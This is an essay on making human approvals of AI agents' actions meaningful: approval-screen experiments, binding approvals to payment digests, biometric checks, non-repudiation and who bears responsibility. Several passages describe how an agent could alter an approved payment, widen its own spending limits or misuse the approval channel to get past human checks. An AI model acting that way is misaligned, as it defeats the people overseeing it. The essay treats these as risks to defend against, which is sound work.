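| People | 1,053 | 34 | 80, or 20 per screen |
| Bad requests | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
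| What people saw | Permission prompts for commands | Descriptions in plain language | From a short description to a statement of consequences |
| What they were doing | Coding | Supervising an agent | Reviewing requests |
| Bad requests refused | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45.0% to 75.8% |
| Harmless requests refused | Not reported | 5.9% | 8.3% to 14.2% |

Session length explains little of the gap, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. Rarity could explain much more. If it had the same effect as in Jeremy Wolfe's picture searches, measured on the bell-curve scale behind d′, a catch rate of 60% would fall to about 24%. This is only a rough indication, because approving commands is a different task from searching pictures.

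Plain language probably helped too. The simulated day in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* kept technical names behind an information button and showed in plain words what the agent was trying to do, including the amount or recipient. But volunteers with the most basic of the four screens saw only a short description and still caught 45%. They had nothing else to do, whereas Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish.

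The seriousness of the requests cannot explain the order. Anthropic's testers saw a clearly dangerous command, while the simulated agent took actions such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass. None of the experiments put the participants' own money or files at risk. Within the simulated day, though, whether people refused depended strongly on what the agent proposed. Of those asked to approve every action, 79% refused to let it post publicly that they were travelling, but few refused the arguably helpful call to the airport. Excluding that call, the group's catch rate would have been 68%.

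The experiments differ in too many ways to separate these causes. A better test would give everyone the same kinds of requests on the same screens and vary only the share of bad requests, from half down to one in a hundred. A finance manager's work is more like Anthropic's test, because fraud is rare and she has other work to do. Her company should therefore not expect a better screen alone to make her catch three quarters of bad requests.

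## Tying an approval to the exact action

Even if the finance manager studies a good screen and approves the right payment, the payment can change before the money leaves. The sixth claim in a sign-off is that the system executed what the person approved. Software can check this far more reliably than it can check whether she read the screen.

### From the payment to its digest and back

For the 48,000-euro payment, the check has six steps:

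1. The company's software writes the payment in a fixed form: payee, account number, amount, currency and date.
2. It computes a digest of that text.
3. The manager's device shows her the same fields.
4. She approves, and her device signs the digest with her secret key.
5. Just before paying, the system that sends the money writes out the payment it is about to make, in the same form, and computes a new digest.
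6. It pays only if the signature is valid and the two digests are identical.

If she approved an account ending in 17 and the agent then changed the ending to 47, the digests would not match and the system would refuse the payment. With SHA-256, a common method that produces 64-character digests, changing one digit of the account number changes about 60 of those characters. The system would also have refused the payments in Rupawalla's simulated bank that were slightly below the approved amount.

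Without a fixed form, the system could refuse an unchanged payment because of the comma in "48,000.00". *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the company ChainIT, therefore calls for rules for decimals, times, accented letters and empty fields. The system could also refuse a payment that a bank holiday moves from Friday to Monday. To avoid this, the proposed form includes the earliest and latest times the payment may go out.

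A digest protects only the fields it covers. If the form contains "supplier 2041" and the payment software looks up the account later, the agent can change the account in the supplier's record and the digest will still match. The form must contain the account number itself. Similarly, an approval to send a file should cover a digest of the file's contents, because a name like report.csv stays the same when the contents change.

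The form should also include a random number that the system uses only once, so that two attempts at the same payment have different digests. The number keeps the payment private if outsiders see the digest. Without it, someone who knew every other detail could try all ten million amounts up to 100,000 euros until one produced the same digest, which an ordinary computer could do in seconds.

Step 5 works only if the system that sends the money builds the second digest from its own payment instruction. If it accepts a digest supplied by the agent, the agent can send the approved digest with a different payment. Blackburn and colleagues require this independent calculation but acknowledge that existing bank systems do not generally accept their approval records. The check may then have to run in software before the payment reaches the bank, and any later change to the payment would go unnoticed.

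In one example, a finance director approves a $60,000 transfer that also needs a second approver. Someone changes the supplier's account between the two approvals. This changes the digest, so the first approval no longer counts and both people have to start again.

In the running example, the fraudster's email arrives before the manager sees the prompt, so the payment she approves already contains the wrong account. The two digests match, and the company pays the fraudster. Blackburn and colleagues list this as a remaining risk, along with collusion and coercion. Their paper reports no tests of the system, which their company sells.

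### What you see is what you sign

Blackburn and colleagues summarise their design as "the person approves the instruction, not a screen". The signature does cover the instruction, but the manager can only see that instruction on a screen. If the screen is wrong, she thinks she is approving one payment while her device signs another.

Designers have long called the goal "what you see is what you sign", a phrase Landrock and Pedersen used in the title of a 1998 article. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) explains that this is hard to achieve because malware can change both what a computer displays and what it sends.

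The sixth claim therefore has two possible meanings. If "what the person approved" means the data she signed, matching digests are enough to support the claim. If it means what she saw, the company also needs evidence for the second claim, that the screen showed that data correctly.

Banks tackled the problem with a second device. The bank sends the customer's phone a one-time code and the payment details it has received, and the customer types the code into the computer only if the details are right. If a thief who controls the computer but not the phone changes the destination account, a customer who checks the details on the phone can see the change.

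Banking apps have weakened this protection, because customers can now enter and confirm a payment on the same phone. Haupert (2019), in *Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung*, a doctoral thesis on mobile banking, concludes that without proper hardware protection, an attacker can exploit this to alter a payment while the customer is making it. The finance manager is better off in one respect, because the agent prepares the payment on the company's server and she approves it on her phone. But the second device helps only if it shows her details taken from the data it is about to sign, rather than a summary written by the agent.

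### The European rule on amount and payee

European law calls the link between a payment and its authentication code "dynamic linking". The payer must know the amount and the payee, and the code must be valid only for that amount and payee. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* also requires the bank to protect the information displayed to the payer from tampering throughout the process.

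The law lets banks choose the technology, and the introduction to the rules lists one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic proofs as options (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018). The European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* goes further, allowing a code to include only a meaningful part of the account number, or none of it, as long as the bank still meets the requirements of Article 5. A bank could store the payee beside a random code on its own server and cancel the code if the payee changes. That protects the payment, but an outsider has to trust the bank's records. If the manager signs a digest of the payment instead, anyone with the manager's public key and the payment details can check it.

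Companies often pay many suppliers in one batch, and the code must then be linked to the total and to every payee. But according to EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, the requirement to make the payer aware of the payees is met if the payer can check the list "should the payer wish to do so". Suppose an agent prepares a batch of 300 payments with one fraudulent account. The wrong account doesn't change the total, so a manager who looks only at the total can't notice it. After she confirms the batch, the code would prevent changes to all 300 entries, including the fraudulent one.

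### Whether bank customers check the details

Experiments with bank customers show how much the protection from a second device depends on people paying attention. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which people received payment details and a code by text message. AlZomai and colleagues later reported that about 21% failed to notice when half the digits of the account number had changed. When only one digit in eight had changed, 61% of the attacks succeeded.

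The 21% figure is more useful for fraud, because a thief needs an account that can receive the money and will rarely find one that differs from the supplier's by a single digit. But the 61% figure shows how badly people compare long numbers, and European account numbers are much longer than eight digits. A computer comparing two digests would catch both changes every time.

*Betrugsschutz beim Online-Banking* (Rötting, Schmuntzsch and Paulisch, 2017), a study at the Technical University of Berlin, found that 28% of participants used the code without checking the amount or the account number. Most participants distrusted a fraudulent email, so they were alert to some fraud. Perhaps they were looking for it in their inbox but not in a message from their own bank.

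In *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, Haupert and Gabert (2019) asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices using the confirmation method they used at home. During the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the account number and showed the false one on the bank's confirmation page. Most customers did not verify their payments at all. Many others compared the details on their second device with the confirmation page, which showed the same false number, instead of with the invoice.

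Dynamic linking would not have stopped this attack, since the code was linked to the account the customers confirmed. Participants who had a technical background or had used several confirmation methods were less likely to fall for it. Haupert holds the banks partly responsible because some give customers misleading information about what to check.

The same attack would get past an automatic check that Alzomai and colleagues proposed. The customer photographs the computer screen, and the phone compares the details in the photograph with those in the bank's message. The phone read the details correctly in 49 of 60 test photographs, and newer cameras would presumably do better. But if the computer showed the thief's account number, as in Haupert and Gabert's test, the two numbers would match and the phone would report no problem.

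The bank customers at least had an invoice with the right account number. When an AI agent reads the invoice and prepares the payment, the manager may have only the agent's version. The invoice itself may also have come from a fraudster, so she would still need to phone the supplier.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The money was in a wallet that required signatures from several authorised people. Their screens showed what looked like a routine transfer, but their valid signatures approved a transaction that gave the thieves control of the wallet.

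A system that checked only signatures and digests would have accepted the transaction, because the right people had signed and the system executed exactly the data they signed. But none of them knowingly approved the theft, because none had seen what the transaction would do. A signature can be genuine even when the signer doesn't know what they are approving. Extra signers did not help, since each saw the same false information.

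This kind of failure is easier to prevent for payments than for many other actions. A payee, an account and an amount always mean the same thing, so a phone can show them in a few lines. A cryptocurrency transaction is harder to summarise because it can call almost any function of a program, including one that changes who owns the wallet. Many commands that AI agents propose are equally hard to summarise.

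Qin and Duan (2026) surveyed 50 wallet users for *What I Sign Is Not What I See*. 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient, but respondents found function names hardest to understand. Qin and Duan then built a screen that explained each request in plain language and labelled its risk in colour, and compared it with an ordinary wallet screen in a simulation.

| Request | Risk | Signed with ordinary screen | Signed with explanation |
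|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organisation | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move or swap tokens | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Allow unlimited spending | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Fraudulent request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

People refused more of the dangerous requests and also signed more of the harmless ones. In the experiment with four approval screens, by contrast, fuller information led people to refuse slightly more of the harmless requests. People may refuse some requests on the ordinary wallet screen merely because they cannot understand them.

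The coloured labels make it hard to tell how much people understood, because anyone could do well by signing when the label was green and refusing when it was red. Participants mentioned the labels more often than any other feature. Qin and Duan also report 64 people in each group, but their percentages fit groups of 52 and 51, so the effect sizes are less certain than they look.

A better explanation would not have saved Bybit if the thieves had controlled the screen that displayed it. The protection has to come from a device the thieves have not compromised. That device must receive the whole transaction, independently determine what it does, show this to the signer and sign the same data. If the device receives only a digest, it can show the signer only 64 meaningless characters.

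### What matching digests prove

*The NOA Action Digest* (Toraman, August 2026), an Internet-Draft, defines a digest that an outside system, such as a payment service, can carry in a reference field, so that a third party, such as an auditor, can later connect the payment to its approval. Toraman insists that matching digests show only that two records refer to the same approved action. They do not prove that the action took place, that it went as planned, or that anything in the records is true.

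In the six-step check, the payment system calculates a digest from the payment it is about to send, and can still refuse to send it. Toraman's digest, by contrast, is sent with the payment as a label, which can be correct even if the payment is wrong. An auditor who wants to confirm the 48,000-euro payment should therefore compare the account and amount on the bank's own statement with the fields the manager signed.

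Even the label means little until the auditor has verified the signatures. Toraman's software includes a test with a forged approval and a forged permission to act. Both pass the digest calculation, which doesn't check signatures, and only the signature check detects them. In Toraman's design, the approval system signs the record and enters the approver's name in it, so the signature shows that the system issued the record but not who pressed the button.

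The digest also doesn't show whether the approver read the request. The evidence is the same whether a device signs a request without opening it or its owner opens, reads and approves it. The digest can't reveal a harmful sequence of actions either. In the auditor example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a perfect digest would confirm that the agent sent exactly the file the user approved, even though the file included invoice lines the user wanted to withhold.

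All of this assumes that only the approver can make the approval. Toraman rejects any claim that authority is unforgeable when the signing key is inside the program the approvals are supposed to control, and admits that the draft's own software still keeps one of its keys there. If the agent can use the approval channel, an approval doesn't show that a person gave it. The company therefore has to keep the manager's key where the agent cannot reach it, which is one reason to put it on her phone behind a fingerprint or face check.

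## What a fingerprint or face check adds, and what non-repudiation means

A fingerprint or face check adds a step that an AI agent cannot perform alone, because somebody has to touch a sensor or look into a camera. This supports the fifth claim in a sign-off, that the approver was the person named in the record. Companies that sell these checks often also promise proof of what the person intended.

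### From the finger to the signature

*Web Authentication* (2026), a standard from the web consortium W3C, describes how passkeys work. When the manager registers her phone, it sends only the public key to the company's server. To approve a payment, she touches the sensor, which passes the scan to a protected component inside the phone. That component compares the scan with the fingerprints enrolled there, and if one matches, the phone signs the server's challenge.

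According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the protected component in Apple devices, the Secure Enclave, stores a mathematical description, or template, of each enrolled finger and discards each new scan after analysing it. The template never leaves the device and contains no information about whose finger it is. The phone can therefore establish that an enrolled finger touched the sensor, but not that it was the manager's.

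The server receives the signature and some signed data, but not the fingerprint itself. The signed data includes two yes-or-no flags. One records that someone was present, which only requires touching a button. The other records that the device verified the user by fingerprint, face or PIN. This flag is the same for all three methods, so an auditor who finds "user verified" in the record can't tell whether the manager used her finger or her assistant typed her PIN.

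By default, the standard calls for verification only if the device supports it. A company that wants verification for payments has to require it and have its server reject signatures without the flag.

W3C acknowledges that verification does not tell the server who the user is. Two verified approvals with the same key indicate that the same user made both, but people who share a device count as one user. The safest course is for the manager to register her phone in person. In one of W3C's examples, an employer instead mails an employee a preconfigured security key and sends a temporary PIN separately. Anyone who intercepted both could approve payments in the employee's name.

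Phones can also copy many passkeys to the owner's other devices, for example through a cloud account. The signed data shows whether a passkey allows this, so a company can refuse such keys. If the company accepts them, a valid signature may come from any of the manager's devices, or from the device of someone who has broken into her cloud account.

### False matches and fake fingers

In 2019 Biometric Update reported Apple's estimate that a random person has a 1 in 50,000 chance of unlocking someone else's device with Touch ID, its fingerprint check, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance with Face ID. If 500 colleagues each touched the manager's phone once, the chance that any of them would unlock it is about 1%, using Apple's figure for a single enrolled finger. Accidental matches are therefore a small problem compared with a deputy whose finger is already enrolled.

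Deliberate forgery is a more serious threat. Fortune (2013) reported in September that a severed finger could not unlock the new iPhone 5S, because the sensor read the living layer beneath the skin. A week later, the security writer Graham Cluley covered a video of hackers bypassing the sensor. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker group, had photographed a fingerprint and made a thin copy to wear over a living finger, so the sensor detected living tissue but read the copied print.

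Both sensors and forgeries have improved since then. In 2020, Paul Rascagneres and Vitor Ventura of Cisco's security group made fake fingerprints with a 3D printer. On the devices they fooled, the fakes worked about 80% of the time on average. The work took months, and some of the laptops they tested rejected every fake.

Face ID varies the order of the images it takes and projects a pattern of dots specific to the device, so that a photograph or recording is less likely to fool it. It also checks that the user's eyes are open and directed at the device, although users can usually switch this check off. Even when it is on, the check shows only that the manager was looking at her phone, and she could have been looking at the approve button rather than the request.

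To fake the manager's fingerprint, a thief needs a good print and her phone. It is easier for a fraudster to send her a false invoice from another country and let her approve it with her own finger.

### Systems that build the approval from the face

With a passkey, the fingerprint unlocks a key that has no mathematical connection to the finger. Some newer designs use the biometric data itself to generate the approval.

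In BIND, a system that Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar (2026), in *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority*, propose, a user authorises an agent for a particular task. The software writes the agent's identity and the limits of the task as a string of bits. It encrypts this string and adds redundant bits that allow a computer to correct errors later. Call the result *A*. The software also converts a new image of the user's face into a string of bits, *F*, and combines the two into a token:

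*T* = *F* ⊕ *A*

The symbol ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The agent carries *T*. When it wants to act, an identity service takes the face code it stored when the user enrolled, *F′*, and calculates

*F′* ⊕ *T* = *A* ⊕ (*F* ⊕ *F′*)

The part in brackets has a 1 wherever the two face codes differ. If both codes come from the same person, they differ in few places, and the error correction can recover *A*. In the best-performing setup, the error correction tolerated differences in about 14% of the bits. Another person's face leaves too many errors, and the calculation produces nothing usable. The same calculation therefore both checks the face and reveals what the agent may do.

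In the best test, which used photographs taken from the front, BIND recognised the right person 96% of the time and never accepted a wrong one. With the same face-recognition model and settings, the recognition rate fell to 89% on a set of photographs with varied poses and lighting. It fell to 75.5% on that set when the token carried four times as much information. With a different setting, BIND accepted the wrong person in 7.8% of comparisons.

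The test also can't show that false matches never happen. The published percentages for the frontal photographs rise in steps of 0.2, which suggests about 500 comparisons of each kind. With no false matches in 500 comparisons, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about one in 170. Apple's stated rate for Face ID is one in a million.

The identity service stores the face codes unencrypted unless its operator adds protection. Anyone who has *F′* can use it in place of *F* in the formula to make a valid token for any agent and any task, since the other inputs are public. A user could then credibly deny having issued a token by blaming the service's staff or a thief who had copied its database. By contrast, a passkey server holds only public keys, which can't produce signatures. Benjamin and colleagues call biometric signals "irrefutable evidence of user presence" but leave a more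 rigorous security analysis to future work. The system also captures the face when the user hands over the task, so it can't show that the user was present when the agent acted.

ZeroBiometrics derives the signing key from a face scan that, it says, nobody stores. The user signs a document that lists what the agent may do, and a gateway between the agent and other services enforces those limits. Biometric Update's *ZeroBiometrics details how biometric AI agent authorization suite works* gives no error rates, which matter a great deal because no two scans of a face are identical. If the software tolerates too little variation, the manager can't sign, and if it tolerates too much, someone who resembles her might be able to sign in her place.

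### The key, the person and the intention

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish two levels of non-repudiation. Key-holder non-repudiation proves that whoever held a secret key made the signature, and they consider this reliably achievable. Intent non-repudiation would also prove that a person understood and intended the specific effect, which they call an open problem. A fingerprint or face check adds evidence that a particular person was there to release the key, which is more than the first level proves but less than the second.

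| Conclusion | Evidence for it | How the manager could still deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Her key signed | A valid signature | "Someone else had a copy of the key" |
| She was present | A fingerprint or face check on a phone she registered in person | "My deputy's finger is enrolled on that phone" |
| She understood and intended the effect | Nothing in the signature | "I didn't know the account was a fraudster's" |

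A 2018 fraud shows the difference between being present and intending to approve. Graham Cluley reported that fitness apps were misusing Touch ID to take money from iPhone users. The apps asked people to rest a finger on the sensor, supposedly to see personal health information, and then brought up a payment of around $100, which the fingerprint approved. The right person was present with a living finger, and the device worked as intended, but the user had not meant to buy anything.

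W3C's definitions contain the same gap. W3C defines user consent as agreement that includes reading and understanding the prompt, and adds that systems often use a touch to indicate it. But the device can detect only the touch. Ben Goldhaber, who works on AI safety, likewise says the signature proves that someone touched the device, not that they thought about what they were approving.

Agents widen the gap because a person may approve a general goal and leave the steps to a model. The signature then covers the goal but has no cryptographic link to the payment the model chose. IETF's *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2025), a draft standard, calls this the "intent-execution separation problem". It proposes identifying each agent by a code computed from its instructions, tools and settings. The code could reveal that someone had altered the agent, but an unaltered agent can still misunderstand what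 its user wanted.

Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography cannot close the gap. They suggest either asking a person to approve each consequential action or proving formally that the action falls within the original instruction. Formal proof works only for precise instructions. Software can prove that a payment is below 50,000 euros, but not that it is "what we owe". If the manager approves the payment itself instead of a general goal, no model stands between her approval and the action, but she may still approve without reading, as people in several experiments did.

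A company can collect evidence, separate from the signature, that the approver understood what she approved. If phone records show that the manager called the supplier's usual number at 10:12, and she then entered the account digits she heard, she can hardly claim later that she never looked at the account. This evidence is circumstantial, but it supports the third conclusion in the table better than a more accurate fingerprint sensor would.

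Many organisations have not reached even the first level. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their computer systems. They infer that about three quarters of deployments lack this kind of accountability. That overstates the result, because an organisation that can trace actions in most of its systems would also have answered no.

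A valid signature does not have to come from a person. Tenki, a cloud-computing company, warns programmers that agents can sign the code they submit. A project that requires signed code but no review will accept an agent's signed work without any human involvement.

### Touch ID on code reviews

Tempo, a company that builds a blockchain for payments, has added a fingerprint check to its code reviews. It calls the system Voight-Kampff, after the test in the film *Blade Runner* that tells humans from replicants. da Silva (2026), in *Human Authorization in Agentic Workflows*, describes the procedure:

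1. GitHub, the service that hosts the code, blocks a proposed change until someone has reviewed it.
2. A reviewer approves the change on GitHub.
3. GitHub notifies Tempo's server, which checks that the notice is genuine and that the review applies to the latest version of the change.
4. The server creates an approval request with a new number and a short expiry time, and sends it to a program on the reviewer's laptop.
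5. The laptop shows which change and version the request concerns, and asks for a fingerprint.
6. The reviewer checks that this is the review they have just submitted, and touches the sensor.
7. The laptop signs the approval. The server verifies it, records the result and tells GitHub that the check has passed.

The secret key cannot leave the laptop, and the server allows only one open request per person so that reviewers don't confuse two prompts. The design protects well against malware or an agent that has obtained a reviewer's GitHub login. Such a program could submit an approval, but the reviewer would then see a fingerprint prompt on their laptop without having just reviewed anything.

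da Silva says the system lets a service ask whether a user "physically approve[d] this exact action". The signature alone does not show this. The signed message contains the request number, the word "approved", an identifier for the key and the time, but neither the code nor its digest. To find out which version the reviewer approved, an auditor has to rely on Tempo's server having matched the number to the right version. Tempo keeps the results in a table that nobody can change later, but an attacker who controlled the server could have recorded a false match in the first place. Adding the digest of the change to the signed message would let outsiders check the match themselves.

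The fingerprint check comes after the review and does not show whether the reviewer read the code. A reviewer who approves on GitHub without opening the code will still recognise the prompt and touch the sensor. Da Silva gives no figures on how many improper approvals the system has stopped.

### Security keys that sign one action

A YubiKey is a small device that plugs into a computer and holds passkeys. In July 2026 its maker, Yubico, released version 5.8 of the device's software, which can sign individual actions as well as logins. Yubico's *Beyond the login* suggests requiring a person to touch the device before an agent can carry out a high-risk decision, such as changing the structure of a live database. In its launch announcement, Yubico (2026) says organisations need "dynamic verification of human intent" and that the device helps provide it. An article on the website of the FIDO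 Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, makes the stronger claim that a touch proves a human "consciously authorized that specific action".

On most YubiKeys, a touch proves only that someone is present, and anybody in the room can provide it. Yubico sells a separate series with a fingerprint reader, and users of other models can set a PIN. The keys also have no screen, so the signer has to trust the computer's display, as Bybit's signers did.

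The feature is also still a preview, which Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* describes as likely to change before the industry agrees on a final standard. Unlike an ordinary passkey, it signs a message exactly as it receives it, so the message can be the payment itself and an auditor can check the signature against it directly. But the signature leaves out the requesting website's address and the presence and verification flags that an ordinary passkey signature includes, so the auditor has to find out some other way whether the signer entered a PIN.

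### Purchases by an agent

In March 2026 Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a system it developed with Google for purchases that an AI agent makes on someone's behalf. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, presents it as a tamper-resistant record that links the buyer's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase. The technical description, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), defines two modes:

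| | Immediate | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Buy these three tennis balls for $5.99 | Buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop |
| What the buyer signs | The final basket and payment | Limits, such as amount and shop |
| How long that signature is valid | About 15 minutes | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Who signs the final purchase | The buyer | The agent, with its own key |

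The immediate mode is a sign-off as defined here, because the buyer approves a specific purchase. Fourez says this mode confirms the buyer was present and approved the shopping cart. In the autonomous mode, the buyer approves a set of limits and may be asleep when the agent pays. According to an article the FIDO Alliance republished, the buyer must complete a biometric step before the agent can buy anything, but that step could be a fingerprint given four weeks earlier.

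Software can enforce only the limits on amount, payee and shop. Details such as brand, colour and size are for information only. If the buyer wanted a child's racket and the agent buys an adult's for $290, every signature will still be valid and the record will show that the agent stayed within its authority.

The agent also influences what the user sees. Google's related payments protocol, AP2, describes a method in which the agent creates the request that the user approves and signs. A careless or compromised agent could therefore ask for wider limits than the user had in mind, and the user would have to notice this before signing.

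Verifiable Intent was still a draft in spring 2026, when PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reported that the two companies were giving their systems to the alliance. Fourez says the record will let the parties resolve disputes quickly and fairly, but the specification does not cover dispute resolution.

### Drug records and prescriptions

Since 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration's 21 CFR Part 11 has set rules for electronic signatures on records that the agency requires from drug makers and other companies. Each signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as authorship, review or approval. Companies must link each signature to its record so that nobody can move the signature to another record by ordinary means.

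A signature without biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user name and a password. During an uninterrupted session, the signer must give both the first time and only one after that. The company must ensure that only the owner of a biometric signature can use it. If that standard is taken literally, no sensor with a false match rate above zero could meet it.

Approval prompts for AI agents would benefit from a field stating what the signature means. A manager could then sign one payment as "supplier confirmed by telephone" and another as "released unchecked under the low-risk rule", and an auditor would not mistake the second for a review. The manager could still choose the wrong label, but that would mean signing a specific false statement, which is harder to excuse than a careless click.

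The US Drug Enforcement Administration's rules for electronic prescriptions of controlled drugs, such as opioids, are a closer parallel to approving an AI agent's actions. An assistant may prepare the prescription, but only the doctor may sign it. The doctor must use two of three factors: a password or similar secret, a biometric check, and a separate physical device. The biometric check may have a false match rate of up to one in 1,000, much higher than Apple's stated rates, but the doctor always needs a second factor.

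These rules also cover what the doctor sees. The screen must show the patient, the drug, its strength, the quantity and the directions, and the doctor must mark each prescription as ready to sign. While the system prompts for the two factors, the screen must still show these details, along with a statement that completing this step legally signs the prescription. If anyone changes the details after the doctor has marked a prescription as ready, the doctor must review it again.

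The prescription rules therefore support three of the six claims: that the signer saw what would happen, that she was the person named in the record, and that the system carried out what she approved. They still cannot make her read what she signs, since a doctor may sign several prescriptions for the same patient with one use of the two factors and can mark them all as ready without looking at any of them.

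### Borrowed phones and forced fingers

Tempo's system guards against some cases like the deputy whose finger is enrolled on the manager's phone. If anyone adds or removes a fingerprint on the laptop, the signing key stops working and the owner has to register again. Without this setting, anyone who knows an Apple device's passcode can enroll a finger and approve with it.

A fingerprint enrolled on the device before the owner registered keeps working, and the server can't detect this because it never receives fingerprints. The company can reduce the risk by issuing the phone itself and watching the manager enroll only her own finger. But unless it also refuses PINs, the manager can still tell her deputy her PIN and have the deputy sign for her. It may be better to give the deputy a separate key and the authority to use it, since people usually share devices so that work can continue when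 one of them is away.

Intego, which sells security software for Macs, points out that someone can force a fingerprint match by pressing a sleeping or drunk owner's finger onto the sensor. Face ID's attention check offers some protection, because a sleeping person's eyes are closed. Neither a fingerprint nor a face check helps if the director stands beside the manager's desk and tells her to approve. The record would correctly show that the right person approved the right payment with her own finger, but the fourth claim, that she had the power to refuse, would be false.

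Some alarm systems have a second code that appears to work normally but silently calls for help. An approval system could offer the same, but with passkeys the manager could not send the signal by using a particular finger, because the server receives the same flag for every finger. The company would have to build the signal into the approval screen. Requiring a second approver in another office is simpler, and an attacker would then have to pressure two people.

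### A gesture that takes two seconds

A fingerprint check may also make careless approval easier, because people use the same gesture to unlock their devices, often more than a hundred times a day, according to Apple. The manager may touch the sensor before she has read the amount, whereas typing a password would at least interrupt her.

Tempo's check was meant to be quick. Da Silva argues that people tend to bypass or disable security measures that make everyday work painful. This is a good reason to make the proof of identity fast, but not necessarily the whole approval. A company can have the manager phone the supplier before she touches the sensor.

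Speed also affects how many approvals a company asks for. At two seconds each, 300 fingerprint checks take ten minutes a day, so nobody has much reason to cut the number of prompts. If each approval required a two-minute review, the 300 would take ten hours, and the company would have to decide which payments needed a person's approval. Because the fingerprint check is so quick, the company may not notice that nobody has time for the review it is supposed to confirm.

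### Workers' fingerprints and the law

An employer that requires fingerprints or face scans also has to comply with privacy law, and its obligations depend largely on where the biometric data goes. Illinois has one of the strictest biometric privacy laws in the United States. Since 2008, a private company there has had to inform people in writing and obtain a written release before it collects their biometric data. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over a reckless or intentional one.

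In 2022 an Illinois appeals court rejected a lawsuit against Apple over Touch ID and Face ID. The court found that Apple neither possessed nor collected the data, because it stayed on users' own devices. An employer whose staff use passkeys on their own phones could make a similar argument. But the case involved customers who had chosen to use the feature, and a court might rule differently if an employer owned the phones and required fingerprints. An employer using a system like BIND, which stores face codes on a server, could not make this argument.

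The European Union's data protection law gives special protection to biometric data that organisations use to identify people. An employer needs explicit consent or another legal ground listed in the law to use this data, and relying on consent is doubtful at work because employees may not feel free to refuse. The United Kingdom has kept largely the same rules. In February 2024 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. The company had not shown why it needed biometric checks when it could have used ID cards or fobs.

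Protecting a 48,000-euro payment is a stronger reason to use biometrics than recording who came to work, but the employer still has to explain why a less intrusive method would not be enough. A security key with a PIN produces the same kind of signature and the same "user verified" flag without biometric data. The main disadvantage is that the manager can lend the key and tell someone the PIN. A company could therefore offer the key to employees who object to fingerprints, and require a second approver for their largest payments.

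## Who answers for a signed approval

A fingerprint can at best prove that the finance manager was present when her phone signed the payment. Suppose she admits that she approved it, and the 48,000 euros turn out to have gone to a fraudster. Her director might reason as follows:

1. The record proves that she approved the payment.
2. Anyone who approves an action has the chance to refuse it.
3. Anyone who has the chance to refuse an action is responsible for its results.
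4. So she is responsible for the loss.

The fourth statement follows from the first three. Her admission establishes the first. The second and third are less certain than they look, because "chance to refuse" and "responsible" can each mean more than one thing.

### Whether the signer could have refused

Almost every approval prompt has a button for refusing, but being able to refuse supports holding an approver responsible only if they can also find out whether refusing is right. Cigna's doctors could presumably have declined to sign a batch of denials, but at an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, without the patients' files, they could not have known which denials to refuse.

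*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. A refuse button meets the first, a way to override the system, but does not give the overseer the other three: enough information to judge the system's decisions, real authority to depart from them, and intentions that fit the role.

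Two of its examples show how the others fail. From 2014 to 2019, a program at Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a program compared tax and welfare records and generated debt notices. Staff had the power to stop a wrong notice, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many staff processed notices without proper review.

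The Polish adviser whose manager forbade overrides had no real chance to refuse. The Australian employee could have refused but had good reasons not to, which is a weaker excuse. Such pressure may not need to be explicit. EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when nobody had spelled them out.

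A signer with no time to read can still refuse to sign. If she signs anyway, she is responsible for vouching for something she hasn't read, which is different from being responsible for any harm that follows. The foreclosure signers swore that they knew facts they had never checked. Each of them can answer for that false statement, even in the many cases where the borrower had defaulted. Whether a signer should also answer for a wrongful eviction depends on whether she could have discovered the mistake. A finance manager with two free hours and the supplier's telephone number can't use lack of time as an excuse for approving without checking or for the resulting loss.

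### The moral crumple zone

In the third statement, the director infers responsibility for the results from a chance to refuse. But several people may have had a chance to prevent the same harm, and the one nearest to it tends to get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, at the human operator's expense.

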